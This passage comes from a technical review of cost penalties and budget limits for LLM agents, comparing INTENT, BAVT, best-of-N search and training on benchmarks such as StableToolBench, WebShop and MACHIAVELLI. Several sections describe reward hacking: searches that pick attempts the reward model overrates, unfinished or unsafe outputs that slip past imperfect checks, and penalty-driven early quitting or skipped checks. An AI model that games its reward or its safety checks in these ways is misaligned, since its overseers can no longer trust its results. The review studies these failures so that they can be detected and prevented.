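because the agent always makes one try and has to start again with probability 1 − p. This gives n = 1/p, so a call with price c costs c/p on average.

In the Google example, the simulation showed that the agent was planning two calls.

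| Planned call | Price | Chance of success | Price ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | 38 | 0.35 | 108.6 |
| Income statement | 11 | 0.97 | 11.3 |
| Total | 49 | | 119.9 |

At face value, the plan cost 49 credits and fit the budget. The risk-adjusted total was 119.9, and half of that is about 60, so INTENT rejected the first call. The agent then proposed a 7-credit tool, which INTENT also rejected because its predicted chance of success was only 0.02. INTENT accepted the third choice, which cost 9 credits. The agent then bought the income statement and the balance sheet, and finished the task for 43 credits.

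The risk factor γ compensates for a pessimistic cost estimate. The formula ignores that an agent can learn from the response to a failed call and improve its next query. At γ = 0.5, INTENT accepts plans with an estimated cost of up to twice the remaining budget. Raising γ saves money but reduces the number of tasks the agent solves.

Under a hard budget, the agent has to finish before the money runs out, and even a perfect estimate of the average cost doesn't fully determine how likely that is. Suppose 50 credits remain. A 10-credit call with a 20% chance of success and a 45-credit call with a 90% chance both have a risk-adjusted cost of 50. The agent can afford five tries at the cheaper call, which give it a 67% chance of success, or one try at the more expensive call, which gives it a 90% chance. The classifier's predictions could also be used to calculate the probability of finishing within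 the budget. For the plan in the table, it is 0.35 × 0.97, or 34%, because the budget leaves no room for a failed call.

INTENT's risk check is less strict than its budget. If the agent immediately repeats a refused call, INTENT allows it as long as the agent can afford it, assuming the call is necessary. A simpler rule guarantees the limit by blocking any call that costs more than the remaining budget. That rule needs prices known in advance, so a tool that charges by the amount of data it returns would need a maximum price.

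### How well INTENT worked

The main test used 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with tools based on real web services. The benchmark has no prices, so the experimenters assigned each tool a random price from 5 to 50 credits and set every budget at 50 credits. A task counted as solved only if the agent stayed within budget and a language model judged the solution correct. Token use is relative to that of the same agent without cost information.

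| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: within budget | Solved | Tokens | GPT-5 nano: within budget | Solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No information about cost | 34.5% | 19.1% | 1.00 | 24.7% | 18.1% | 1.00 |
| Prompt with prices and spending | 67.2% | 30.9% | 0.56 | 87.6% | 48.5% | 0.76 |
| Depth-first search that drops unaffordable branches | 100% | 44.9% | 1.14 | 100% | 57.2% | 1.08 |
| BATS | 100% | 53.0% | 4.13 | 100% | 52.8% | 5.76 |
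| INTENT | 100% | 63.8% | 1.70 | 100% | 76.0% | 2.40 |

Overspending explains only part of the prompted agents' failures. Among the runs that stayed within budget, they solved 46% with GPT-4.1 mini and 55% with GPT-5 nano, well below INTENT. The prompt saved tokens, while INTENT used more because of its simulations. An exhaustive search found a solution within budget for about 82% of the tasks, so INTENT with GPT-5 nano was close to the highest score the search showed to be possible.

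The BATS figures come from a reproduction. BATS normally gives each tool its own allowance, but the experimenters adapted it to a shared budget and capped the number of checks it could make. These changes may partly explain its low score with GPT-5 nano.

Simpler versions of INTENT kept much of its advantage with GPT-4.1 mini:

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.8% |
| Each tool's past success rate instead of the classifier | 62.7% |
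| Check on the next call only, with no simulated plan | 60.2% |
| Every call assumed to succeed | 59.3% |

A developer with logs of past calls could therefore start by dividing each tool's price by its past success rate, and add the simulation later if the results justify it. The full method leaves the agent's weights unchanged but needs two helper models. The experimenters trained the response-writing model on about 28,000 successful tool calls and the classifier on up to 86,000 labelled calls. In a separate test, INTENT did well with only a few thousand logs.

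Another test varied the prices of the tools that the benchmark lists as reference solutions, from a 50% discount to a 50% increase. The prompted agent's success rate varied a lot, while INTENT's stayed high and varied much less. In a test that varied the budget instead, INTENT with a tight budget performed about as well as the prompted agent with a much larger one. These results support using a limit when prices change, although they compare it with a prompt, not a penalty.

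The random prices may make the test easier than real purchasing. In this market, a 7-credit tool is as likely to be good as a 45-credit one, so an agent that can't afford its first choice can often find a cheap substitute. If better tools cost more, an agent that refuses an expensive call may have no adequate alternative. GPT-4.1 mini labelled the classifier's training data and also judged the solutions, so INTENT may be partly fitted to that model's scoring.

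### Dividing a budget among branches

INTENT follows one course of action without spending its budget on alternatives, whereas BAVT, the fixed-budget tree search in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, explores several. BAVT gives each state a value from 0.1 to 1.0 based on progress, and the remaining budget determines how strongly the search favours states with high values.

Let r be the share of the budget that remains. BAVT calculates it separately for tool calls and tokens and uses the smaller share. The probability of continuing from state i is

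P(i) = V(i)^(1/r) / (the sum of V(j)^(1/r) over all available states j)

Suppose two states have values of 0.6 and 0.4. With the full budget, the exponent is 1 and the probabilities are 60% and 40%. With a quarter of the budget left, the exponent is 4. The weights are then 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 and 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, and the better state has a probability of 0.1296/0.1552, or 84%.

| Budget left | Exponent | State with value 0.6 | State with value 0.4 |
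|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 50% | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 25% | 4 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 10 | 98% | 2% |

The search thus explores widely at first and concentrates on the best branch as the budget runs out. The rule requires positive values, but a penalised total T is often negative, so the rule can't use T directly. Replacing V with exp(T/β) would solve this. Raising that to the power 1/r gives exp(T/(βr)), the steering weight from the ideal reweighting, with β shrinking in proportion to the remaining budget. The BAVT experiments don't test this combination.

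BAVT also keeps a reserve for the final answer. If it has no answer when the tool calls run out or only 20% of the tokens remain, it answers from the most promising state. If it does have an answer, it keeps searching for a better one until the budget is gone. An easy question can therefore use as much of the budget as a hard one, a waste that a penalty on tokens and tool calls would be meant to prevent.

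The test used four sets of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The comparison method ran independent attempts until it reached the same limits on calls and tokens, then took a majority vote. The table gives the average share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

| Model | Majority vote, 5 calls | Majority vote, 20 calls | BAVT, 5 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.4% | 33.4% | 33.8% |
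| Qwen3-30B | 28.9% | 29.3% | 38.6% |

The paper claims that BAVT on a small budget beats the majority-vote baseline with four times the resources. The averages support this, but only weakly for GPT-OSS-20B, where the difference is 0.4 percentage points, without error bars, and BAVT scored slightly lower on one of the four sets (37% compared with 38%). It is safer to call this a tie at a quarter of the budget, which is still a large saving. BAVT's lead is clear for Qwen3-30B, but quadrupling the budget barely helped the baseline, so beating it at 20 calls was hardly more difficult than beating it at five.

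In a breakdown of the improvement for GPT-OSS-20B with ten calls, majority voting scored 26.8%. A tree that chose its next state at random scored 21.5%, because it spread its calls over too many branches. Choosing states in proportion to their values raised the score to 30.9%, and adding the budget-dependent exponent raised it to 38.8%. The exponent is never below 1, so the search is always at least as selective as it would be without it. A fixed exponent of 2 or 3 might have produced part of the gain, but the paper doesn't report testing one.

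BAVT had only one tool, a Wikipedia search, and every call cost the same. Its rule for choosing a state depends on how much budget is left but not on how much the next step will cost. With prices like those in the INTENT experiment, it could pick a promising state whose next call would exceed the remaining budget. Dividing by the chance of success, as INTENT does, would give the search an estimate of that cost.

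### Comparing a limit with a tuned penalty

These experiments show that a limit works better when the agent can plan for it. They can't show that limits work better than penalties, because none of them compares a limit with a penalty whose weight has been tuned.

*Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) trains a small model to decide how many answers to sample, with fixed penalties on the number of answers and rounds. It shows that these penalties correspond to limits on average use, but leaves training to meet a prescribed budget to future work. An average limit wouldn't protect a prepaid account, since one task can still use far more than its share.

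*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) handles several budgets at once. It penalizes the probability of overspending, measured against a tolerance, and gives each budget its own weight. This suggests that a weight tuned for one budget shouldn't be reused for another without checking. Because the method tolerates some probability of overspending, the penalty alone doesn't guarantee that a particular run will stay within its limit.

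Risk-adjusted costs could improve penalties as well. When a search scores an unfinished plan, it has to estimate what the rest will cost. At λ = 0.01 per credit, the two-call plan for Google's accounts loses 0.49 points before allowing for failed calls and 1.2 points after. A search that uses the lower figure will favour cheap, unreliable tools more than it should. This bias follows from the arithmetic, but its effect on task success needs testing.

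StableToolBench would suit a direct comparison. An experimenter could choose λ on one set of tasks so that the penalised agent spends about 25 credits on average, as INTENT did with GPT-4.1 mini. On a second set, the experimenter would record how many tasks each method solves and how often the penalised agent exceeds 50 credits. Repeating the test with the same λ and all prices raised by half would show how much a price change affects the results.

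The penalised agent might solve more tasks in total, because it could spend more on the hard ones. A 70-credit run is a failure for a user with a separate 50-credit allowance for each task, but not for one who only needs to keep the monthly total down.

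## How a penalised target goes wrong and how to notice

A search returns the candidate with the highest total score, even when that score no longer reflects what the user wants. The agent may stop before finishing the task, or the reward model may overrate a bad trajectory. A penalty may also reduce one unwanted effect by increasing another, or measure the wrong thing. These failures can happen even when nobody is trying to steer the agent towards harm.

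### Stopping too early

Suppose the invented purchases A to D have a fifth rival, E, in which the agent stops immediately. E takes no actions and has a learned score of −3. A length penalty leaves E's total at −3 whatever the weight, while the total of C, the three-action purchase, is 0.4 − 3λ. E therefore beats C when

−3 > 0.4 − 3λ, which means λ > 3.4/3, or about 1.13

| λ | A | B | C | D | E |
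|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −3.6 | −2.4 | **−2.0** | −2.3 | −3.0 |
| 1.0 | −5.0 | −3.4 | **−2.6** | −3.1 | −3.0 |
| 1.2 | −6.4 | −4.4 | −3.2 | −3.9 | **−3.0** |

The unweighted penalty (λ = 1) is just below this threshold. At λ = 1.2, the search ranks doing nothing highest, although the reward model rates C as 30 times (e^3.4) as likely as E to fit the instruction.

The threshold equals the score gained by finishing divided by the number of actions it takes, so it falls as tasks get longer. If the shortest acceptable attempt took 30 actions and scored 3.4 points more than stopping, the search would choose to stop at any weight above 0.11. A weight that works for shopping can make an agent give up on a longer task.

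The average number of actions can hide this failure. An agent that quits immediately on a tenth of tasks and takes five actions on the rest averages 4.5, which looks like a modest gain in efficiency. The share of runs that end without a purchase reveals the problem.

Researchers have seen similar behaviour when training agents. *T-Search* is a 2026 agent that gathers passages to support an answer. Early in its training, rewards that included precision (the share of returned passages that are relevant) made it search less and finish with incomplete evidence. With a reward for recall (the share of needed passages it found), it made more searches as training went on, and its best-of-four accuracy on held-out English questions rose from 47% to 65%. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can lead agents to avoid tools altogether.

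Having no penalty causes the opposite problem. In *SAAS* (2026), an agent rewarded only for its final answers was searching on nearly every question by training step 50, and never learned when a search was necessary.

A search at inference time can select attempts in which the agent quits, even though it can't teach the agent to quit. If the agent quits in 3% of attempts, a set of ten includes at least one such attempt 26% of the time.

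The simplest remedy is to skip unfinished attempts, as the best-of-N pseudocode does. WebShop logs whether the agent clicked "buy", so this check is exact and removes E, but it keeps C, a completed purchase of a poor match. A floor on the learned score can remove both C and E. Scores can be higher overall for some instructions than for others, so it is safer to set the floor relative to the best candidate for the same instruction. If the search accepts only candidates within one point of the best score, A and B remain, and B wins at every weight above 0.2.

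Another option is to exempt the first few actions from the penalty. If the penalty starts at the fourth action, C isn't penalised and E can't outscore it at any weight. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses such an allowance to train tool-calling agents, because a flat penalty would discourage legitimate information-gathering. If a task's reference solution has four calls, the agent can make six before the penalty applies.

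### When the completion check makes mistakes

Many tasks have no equivalent of the "buy" click, so a second model has to judge whether the agent has finished. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied what happens when a search filters candidates with an imperfect check and then picks the highest score. Their check was for safety, but the same reasoning applies to completion. If 1% of attempts pass wrongly and score higher than every attempt that passes rightly, the chance of choosing one of them is

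1 − 0.99^N

This is about 10% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred, so a check that rarely errs can still fail often when the agent makes many attempts.

Wachi and colleagues' main experiment sampled 256 responses to each of 714 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. They filtered the responses with a safety classifier, ranked the rest with a reward model called Beaver, and judged the safety of each top-ranked response with a different classifier. The share of top-ranked responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. In most of those cases, a safe response was available but scored lower than an unsafe one. When they replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same responses and filter, the share at 256 samples fell to 6.8%.

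A length penalty could make such errors more common, because an attempt that only looks finished has often skipped some of the work. If it skips three actions, a penalty weight of 0.3 per action gives it a 0.9-point advantage. This effect on errors is an inference, because Wachi and colleagues tested only written responses and used no length penalty. Their theory covers best-of-N over independent trajectories but not tree search.

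### Exploiting errors in the reward model

A wider search is more likely to find a candidate that the reward model overrates. The learned score can then keep rising while the task reward falls, as in this invented example of a shopping agent. Ordinary attempts make up 78% of the total, with a learned score of 1 and a task reward of 0.6. Another 20% are good, with a score of 2 and a reward of 0.9. In the remaining 2%, the agent buys a poor product whose listing repeats the words of the instruction, which gives a score of 3 but a reward of only 0.2.

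| Attempts | Average learned score of the winner | Average task reward of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 1.96 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 2.45 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 2.87 | 0.29 |

With seven attempts, the search usually finds a good purchase and seldom comes across the overrated product. Attempts beyond the seventh mainly raise the chance of buying the overrated one.

The same calculation works for a real reward model. Let u be a candidate's rank by learned score within its task, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let r(u) be the average task reward at that rank. All N candidates rank at or below u with probability u^N, so the winner's rank has density Nu^(N−1). This gives

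average task reward with N attempts = ∫₀¹ r(u) N u^(N−1) du

An experimenter who estimates r(u) once on held-out tasks can find the best N without a new run for each value. With a penalty, the ranking has to use the penalised total.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues call the peak in true reward the hacking threshold in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). They prove that, under certain conditions, the true-reward curve has at most one turning point. They describe hacking as inevitable, but their theorem also allows the true reward to keep rising or to fall from the start.

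### Experiments with written responses

The usual experiment follows *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A "gold" reward model stands in for the user and labels the training data. A second reward model, the proxy, learns from those labels. The search maximises the proxy's score while the experimenters track the gold score.

Khalaf and colleagues used this design with 800 prompts and generated 12,600 responses to each with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, in some runs with noise in 25% of the labels. In the runs where hacking appeared, the gold score rose and then fell as N grew.

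In a separate synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. With about 50 or more samples, the score-weighted random pick that approximates the ideal reweighting gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N. The strength of the weighting needs tuning on examples with known true rewards.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, tested four reward models on school mathematics problems, with up to 8,192 responses per problem. They compared best-of-N with a pessimistic method that limits how much more likely any response can become than under the base model, Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base model.

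| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, sampling thousands of extra responses gave worse answers than sampling just one. Best-of-N worked well with the two strongest reward models, and pessimism made little difference there. Huang and colleagues note that many of the differences between the two methods across their tasks aren't statistically significant.

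More training data improves a reward model only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best gain in gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, over a range of 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Chen and colleagues' 2,436 shopping pairs are near the lower end of that range. Combining several reward models is another remedy, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that it takes too many resources to be practical.

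### Evidence from agents

*AgentPRM* contains the closest test on multi-step agents. It used beam search, which at each step tries several actions from each partial trajectory it has kept, then keeps the highest-scoring results. The table gives WebShop scores as the search widened from two trajectories with two actions each (2 × 2) to eight trajectories with eight actions each (8 × 8).

| Agent | What scored the steps | 2 × 2 | 4 × 4 | 8 × 8 |
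|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | outcome model | 19.5 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AgentPRM | 30.5 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | outcome model | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AgentPRM | 61.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 |

The outcome model predicts whether a trajectory fulfils the instruction. When it guided the smaller agent, the widest search scored less than half as much as the narrowest. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but the published table doesn't include the learned scores, so we can't confirm that they rose as task performance fell. The drop could also have happened because the outcome model learned from the results of whole trajectories but had to score unfinished ones. On BabyAI, a simple game, its results with the smaller agent rose from 73.8 to 78.8 as the search widened.

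The depth of a search may matter as well as its width. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) analyses overestimation in beam search and treats best-of-N as a search only one step deep. A deeper search picks a maximum at every step, so it has more chances to follow an overrated branch.

Neither AgentPRM nor the studies of written responses included a penalty on actions or price. As of October 2026, no one appears to have tested whether such a penalty makes an agent's search more likely to exploit its reward model.

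### Whether a penalty makes exploitation worse

A penalty should help in one respect, because the search no longer ranks trajectories by learned score alone and can reject an overrated one that is long or expensive. The penalty itself adds no error when the length or expense is read directly from a log.

A penalty may favour trajectories that are rare in the reward model's training data. If few training examples were short, for instance, the scores of short trajectories will be less accurate. If an agent chooses the highest-scoring of five equally good attempts, and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution, the winner's score will be too high by about 1.16 standard deviations on average. That is 0.6 points if the standard deviation is 0.5 and 1.7 points if it is 1.5. A penalty that shifts the choice from familiar to unfamiliar trajectories could therefore increase the overestimate.

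*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length during training didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Its models were trained to write text, so it is weak evidence about an agent's clicks. A direct test would compare the learned score with the task reward separately for short and long trajectories. If the learned score overstates the quality of short trajectories more than long ones, the reward model needs more short examples, both good and bad.

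According to Chen and colleagues, the most common predictable error occurs when an instruction has several conditions and the reward model fails to account for some of them. In their example, it accounted for price and size but not for a detail about fluoride in the product description. If two products score equally because of this error, any price penalty, however small, selects the cheaper one, so changing λ won't fix the problem.

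In another example, the agent had to buy a blackout shade but failed to choose both the colour and the size, and the reward model prioritised the colour. With a length penalty, an attempt that skips the size also gets a smaller penalty because it uses one click fewer. Chen and colleagues suggest training on more detailed conditions and having a prompted language model adjust the scores using general knowledge. An experimenter can look for such errors by checking how often the highest-scoring attempt on held-out tasks meets each type of condition.

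### Moving the cost elsewhere

An agent can take fewer actions by doing more in each one. This can't happen in WebShop, where an action is a single click or query, but an agent that writes code can load fifty pages with one script. *Synthesize and Reward* avoids a similar problem by counting tool calls instead of steps, since one step can contain several parallel calls. If the number of actions falls but the number of page loads or calls doesn't, the penalty has changed only how the agent groups its work into actions.

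Reducing one quantity the user wants kept low can also raise another. An agent that buys the first suitable product to save clicks can easily miss a cheaper one, though the side effects on price in the WebShop experiment may have been noise. The remedy is to record all such quantities, including those without a penalty, and to set a limit on any that rise too far.

More seriously, the penalty can remove useful checks. An agent might buy the same product in two attempts, taking four actions in one and six in the other because it opened the description and went back. At λ = 0.1, the two extra actions lower the careful attempt's score by 0.2 points. That attempt wins only if the reward model gives it at least that much credit for the extra evidence. The search compares finished attempts, so a check that found nothing wrong looks like waste, even if checking was sensible at the time.

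Measures of progress can also undervalue useful steps. BAVT gives no credit to a step that adds no progress, which may include a check that confirms what the agent already believed. AgentPRM gives the example of an agent that must temporarily leave its target page to log in before it can post a comment.

Research on written reasoning offers indirect and conflicting evidence about how much these checks matter:

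- *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) argues that a penalty on total length can't distinguish essential steps from redundant ones. Its training method penalises a step more if it adds little to the model's probability of reaching the correct answer. This shortened the reasoning by 64.3% on average and raised accuracy by 5.7%.
- *ThinknCheck* (2026) tested a small model that checks whether documents support a claim. Its accuracy was highest with reasoning of medium length, and very short reasoning often went with wrongly accepted claims. The paper cautions that length isn't the cause, because harder claims also lead to longer reasoning.
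- In *ELAIPBench* (2025), a test of understanding research papers, about half of the models' reasoning consisted of self-checks. Many of these restated the question and started again without helping.

The checks an agent cuts can therefore be either wasteful or necessary. None of these papers counted an agent's checks before and after adding a penalty on actions or tool calls, so we still don't know how often penalties remove useful checks.

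One remedy is to move the check outside the penalised trajectory. After the search chooses a product, the agent can open the description and compare it with the instruction before buying. If the product doesn't match, the agent moves on to the candidate with the next-highest total. This usually takes one check per purchase, and the penalty can't remove that check.

### Measuring the wrong cost

A penalty can work as intended but apply to a price that differs from what the user pays. Suppose one product costs $30 plus $15 for delivery, and another costs $40 with free delivery. At λ = 0.05 per dollar, a penalty on list price puts the first product 0.5 points ahead, while a penalty on the full cost puts it 0.25 points behind. Pack sizes cause similar mistakes. If the user needs two speakers, a single one at $18 appears cheaper than a pair at $28, although buying two singles would cost $36.

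The agent may have to go as far as the checkout to find the full cost. A length penalty discourages those extra steps, so a user who applies both penalties may have to exempt these steps from the length penalty. If the shop publishes its delivery charges, a program can add them to the price without any clicks.

A penalty on the number of actions treats every action alike. It is the same for four page views and one payment as for three page views and two payments, although in the second case the agent may have paid twice for the same order. A larger penalty for payments would help, but a hard limit of one payment per task is safer. If the user cares about waiting time, the penalty should be based on seconds, because a click may take two seconds and a long-running tool call a minute.

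The remedy for all of these problems is to compare the measured cost on a sample of tasks with an independent record, such as the final bill or the total running time. If the two rank trajectories differently, the cost measure needs changing before anyone tunes λ.

### Finding the cause

Several of these failures lower task reward, so a fall in task reward doesn't identify the cause. If the best-of-N attempts were saved, the experimenter can narrow down the cause without running the agent again. The experimenter first sets λ to 0 and recomputes the choices. If task reward recovers, the penalty was probably favouring unfinished attempts, skipped checks or poor matches. Next, still at λ = 0, the experimenter draws smaller sets from the saved attempts. If task reward is higher with five attempts than with fifty, the search is probably exploiting the reward model. A wrongly measured cost may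 leave task reward unchanged and show up only in the bill.

| Failure | Mechanism | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping too early | The saving in actions outweighs the loss of score | More runs end without a purchase | Completion check, score floor or free first actions |
| False completion | An unfinished attempt passes the check and scores well | A second check rejects more winners as N grows | Better check, different reward model or smaller N |
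| Overrated trajectory | A wider search finds larger errors in the learned score | Learned score rises with N while task reward falls | Smaller N, softer choice or better reward model |
| Overlooked condition | The reward model gives no weight to part of the instruction | Winners often fail the same type of condition | Training pairs that differ in that condition |
| Packed actions | One action contains several operations | Actions fall but calls or page loads don't | Count the operations |
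| Shifted cost | Saving one resource uses more of another | A cost without a penalty rises | Record all costs and limit those that rise |
| Skipped checks | A check that finds no problem only adds cost | Agents open fewer descriptions and miss more conditions | Check the winner before the final step |
| Wrong cost | The number in the penalty omits part of the real cost | The measured cost falls but the bill or waiting time doesn't | Use the full cost and compare it with an independent record |

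## Compared with training the agent for the behaviour

Training can build a preference into the agent itself. An agent that earns less reward for long routes during training learns to prefer short ones, and can then take a short route on its first attempt without a search. Chen and colleagues object that a fine-tuned agent's behaviour is fixed, but they didn't test their penalties against such an agent.

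Chen and colleagues compared search with training on ScienceWorld, without a penalty. They fine-tuned VILA, the network behind their reward model, to act as an agent, and it scored 18.6. Phi, guided by the reward model, scored 20.0 with best-of-N and 28.3 with tree search. They conclude that learning to act is harder than learning to judge actions. This is weak evidence, because the two agents had different base models and the search could explore ten trajectories per task. Fine-tuning Phi on the same synthetic trajectories would have been a fairer test. Neither system was given a preference to follow, so the result doesn't show whether search or training is better for steering.

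### A direct comparison in text-based games

The closest test of the two approaches, *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), compared them on ten games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark in which an agent reads a scene, picks one of the listed actions and collects points. Each action carries labels for harms such as deception, stealing and killing. Unlike language-model agents, the agents tested can't write their own actions. A small language model turns the text into numbers, and a network trained by reinforcement learning estimates Q(s,a), the points that action a will eventually bring in scene s. Each game had its own agent, trained for 50,000 steps.

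One group of agents trained with a penalty. Whenever a classifier's harm score for an action passed a threshold, the training procedure subtracted a fixed amount from that action's value:

Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − λ if the action looks harmful, and Q(s,a) otherwise

The other method leaves the trained agent alone and changes how it picks actions during play. Mujtaba and colleagues trained a classifier for each type of harm on a separate set of games, with an average accuracy of 88.8%. They turned its outputs into probabilities that favour harmless actions, then mixed these with the agent's own:

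π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a)

At α = 0 the agent plays as before, and at α = 1 the classifier makes every choice. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and harms on a scale where random play scores 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Intended harm | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unsteered | 29.67 | 162.05 | 141.78 | 171.50 | 162.21 |
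| Penalty in training | 27.65 | 105.70 | 98.38 | 113.78 | 102.31 |
| Mixing, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 78.91 | 75.32 | 100.97 |
| Mixing, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 64.56 | 47.10 | 50.41 |

Training gave a much better trade-off between total violations and points. It removed 91% of the violations that the unsteered agent committed beyond the level of random play, and kept 89% of the points that agent earned beyond that level. Mixing at half weight removed nearly all of the extra violations but kept only 20% of the extra points. Mujtaba and colleagues describe their method as better aligned than training with a penalty. This is true for violations alone, where their method is 5.6 points lower, but it also earns 12 fewer game points than the trained agent, which earns 27.65.

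Mixing did better when it targeted a single harm. At half weight, it reduced deception and intended harm well below the level of the penalty-trained agents, but it reduced killing no more than training did. Full weight halved killing, but the agent then earned no more points than a random player. The comparison gave mixing an advantage, because each mixed agent had only one harm to avoid, while the training penalty covered harm to others, rule-breaking and the pursuit of power together.

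The study also included a language-model agent, Llama 2 7B, which picked actions from a prompt. Adding an ethical statement to the prompt lowered its total violations from 103.58 to 96.98 and its points from 12.84 to 12.39. The agent barely outscored random play, so these figures can't show how well a prompt would restrain a capable agent.

### Why mixing lost so many points

Part of the loss comes from the formula. Suppose a scene offers three harmless actions, and the agent gives them probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%. The classifier has no reason to prefer any of them, so it gives each a third. At half weight, the probability of the best action falls to

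0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 33.3% = 61.7%

The agent therefore plays worse in a scene where it needed no steering. Now suppose the action the agent would choose 90% of the time is a killing, and the classifier gives it a probability of zero. At half weight, the agent still picks it 45% of the time, so the steering is too weak in a scene that needs it.

The exponential reweighting for a penalised target avoids both problems because it multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on the action's penalty. If all three actions have the same penalty, the factors cancel and the probabilities stay at 90%, 5% and 5%. An action with a very high penalty has its probability reduced almost to zero. The results in the table therefore measure one way of steering at inference time, and a poor one for keeping points. A cleaner comparison would subtract the training penalty from the unsteered agent's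 values only during play.

Training has another advantage, which a better formula wouldn't remove. While an agent trains with the penalty, it can discover other ways to earn points, and its value estimates come to reflect the actions it will take later. An agent steered only during play has estimates based on how it would act without steering. If its usual route to a treasure starts with a robbery and the classifier blocks the robbery, the agent ends up in scenes it seldom saw in training and may play them badly. Best-of-N and tree search suffer less from this than action-by-action mixing, because they follow each route to its end before choosing one.

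### Adjusting and undoing the training

The mixing weight can change from one game to the next, and the classifiers worked on games they hadn't seen, whereas the penalty-trained agents needed several hours of new training per game. Mujtaba and colleagues also used their method to steer those agents further away from harm. This reduced many types of violation again, but by less than it did for the unsteered agent.

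Mujtaba and colleagues then steered the penalty-trained agents towards harm. Deception, killing and intended harm rose close to the levels of agents trained without a penalty. Stealing, trespassing and unfairness rose only a little, perhaps because fewer scenes offer opportunities for them. The researchers present this as a way to correct training that aimed at the wrong thing. It also means that whoever controls the reward target or the action probabilities can undo much of a restraint learned in training. An operator who wants the restraint to last therefore has to protect the reward target as well.

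Steering away from one harm could increase another. Killing and physical harm tended to fall together, while deception and spying tended to rise as they fell, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. A user who adjusts one weight therefore has to watch the other harms.

### Training language-model agents with a penalty

For agents that write their own actions, *From History to State* gives an example that needs little computation per step. It keeps the base model fixed and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each type of task. The adapter first learns to imitate successful runs. Reinforcement learning then rewards progress and penalises every step, as well as invalid or repeated actions. With Qwen3-8B, the resulting agent made an exactly correct purchase in 76.8% of its WebShop tasks. Chen and colleagues' score of 66.8 for tree search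 isn't comparable because it includes partial credit.

The trained agent used about 3,400 tokens per WebShop episode, compared with 47,000 for a prompted agent that reread its whole history before each action. Most of this saving comes from replacing the history with a short summary of the agent's progress, which cut each turn's prompt from 3,100 tokens to 490. Dividing the totals by the tokens per turn suggests that the trained agent took about 7 turns per episode and the prompted agent about 15. But on ScienceWorld, the same calculation gives about 37 turns for the trained agent and 21 for the prompted one. These figures are rough because the totals may include text that the agents wrote. The step cost was also one of several terms in the reward, so it may have had little to do with either change.

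Best-of-N selection can make a behaviour at most N times as likely, but reinforcement learning has no such limit. Like selection, it starts with behaviour that the agent sometimes shows, but each round of training makes that behaviour more common, and the next round builds on the increase.

Choosing the weight is harder with training, though, because testing each one requires a separate training run. A developer who plans to train can first use saved best-of-N attempts to estimate the exchange rate users want. This works only if the penalty is in units of task reward, not learned score.

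### Training once for adjustable weights

A model can train on many different preferences and learn to follow whichever one the user supplies. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the preference in the prompt as weights, before the user's question, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". During training, the weights vary from prompt to prompt, and the reward for each answer is the sum of its scores, weighted as the prompt specifies. After training, the user changes the behaviour by changing the percentages.

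He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, also place the weights before the prompt, but they add a second aim to maximising the weighted sum. Their method penalises the model when its average scores lie too far from the weights. A toy task shows why a weighted sum may not be enough. A fisherman can catch fish or gather wood, and the user wants a certain balance. He and colleagues trained nine agents on nine weighted sums, and their results tended towards one resource or the other. The single agent trained with the second aim stayed close to the requested balance. A price penalty can skip a compromise in the same way as a weighted sum.

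A drawback of the second aim is that it penalises scores above the target as well as below it. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, scores of 0.8 and 0.5 are further from the target than scores of 0.8 and 0.2, although they are better. The weighted sum is higher for the better scores, so the outcome depends on how training balances the two aims.

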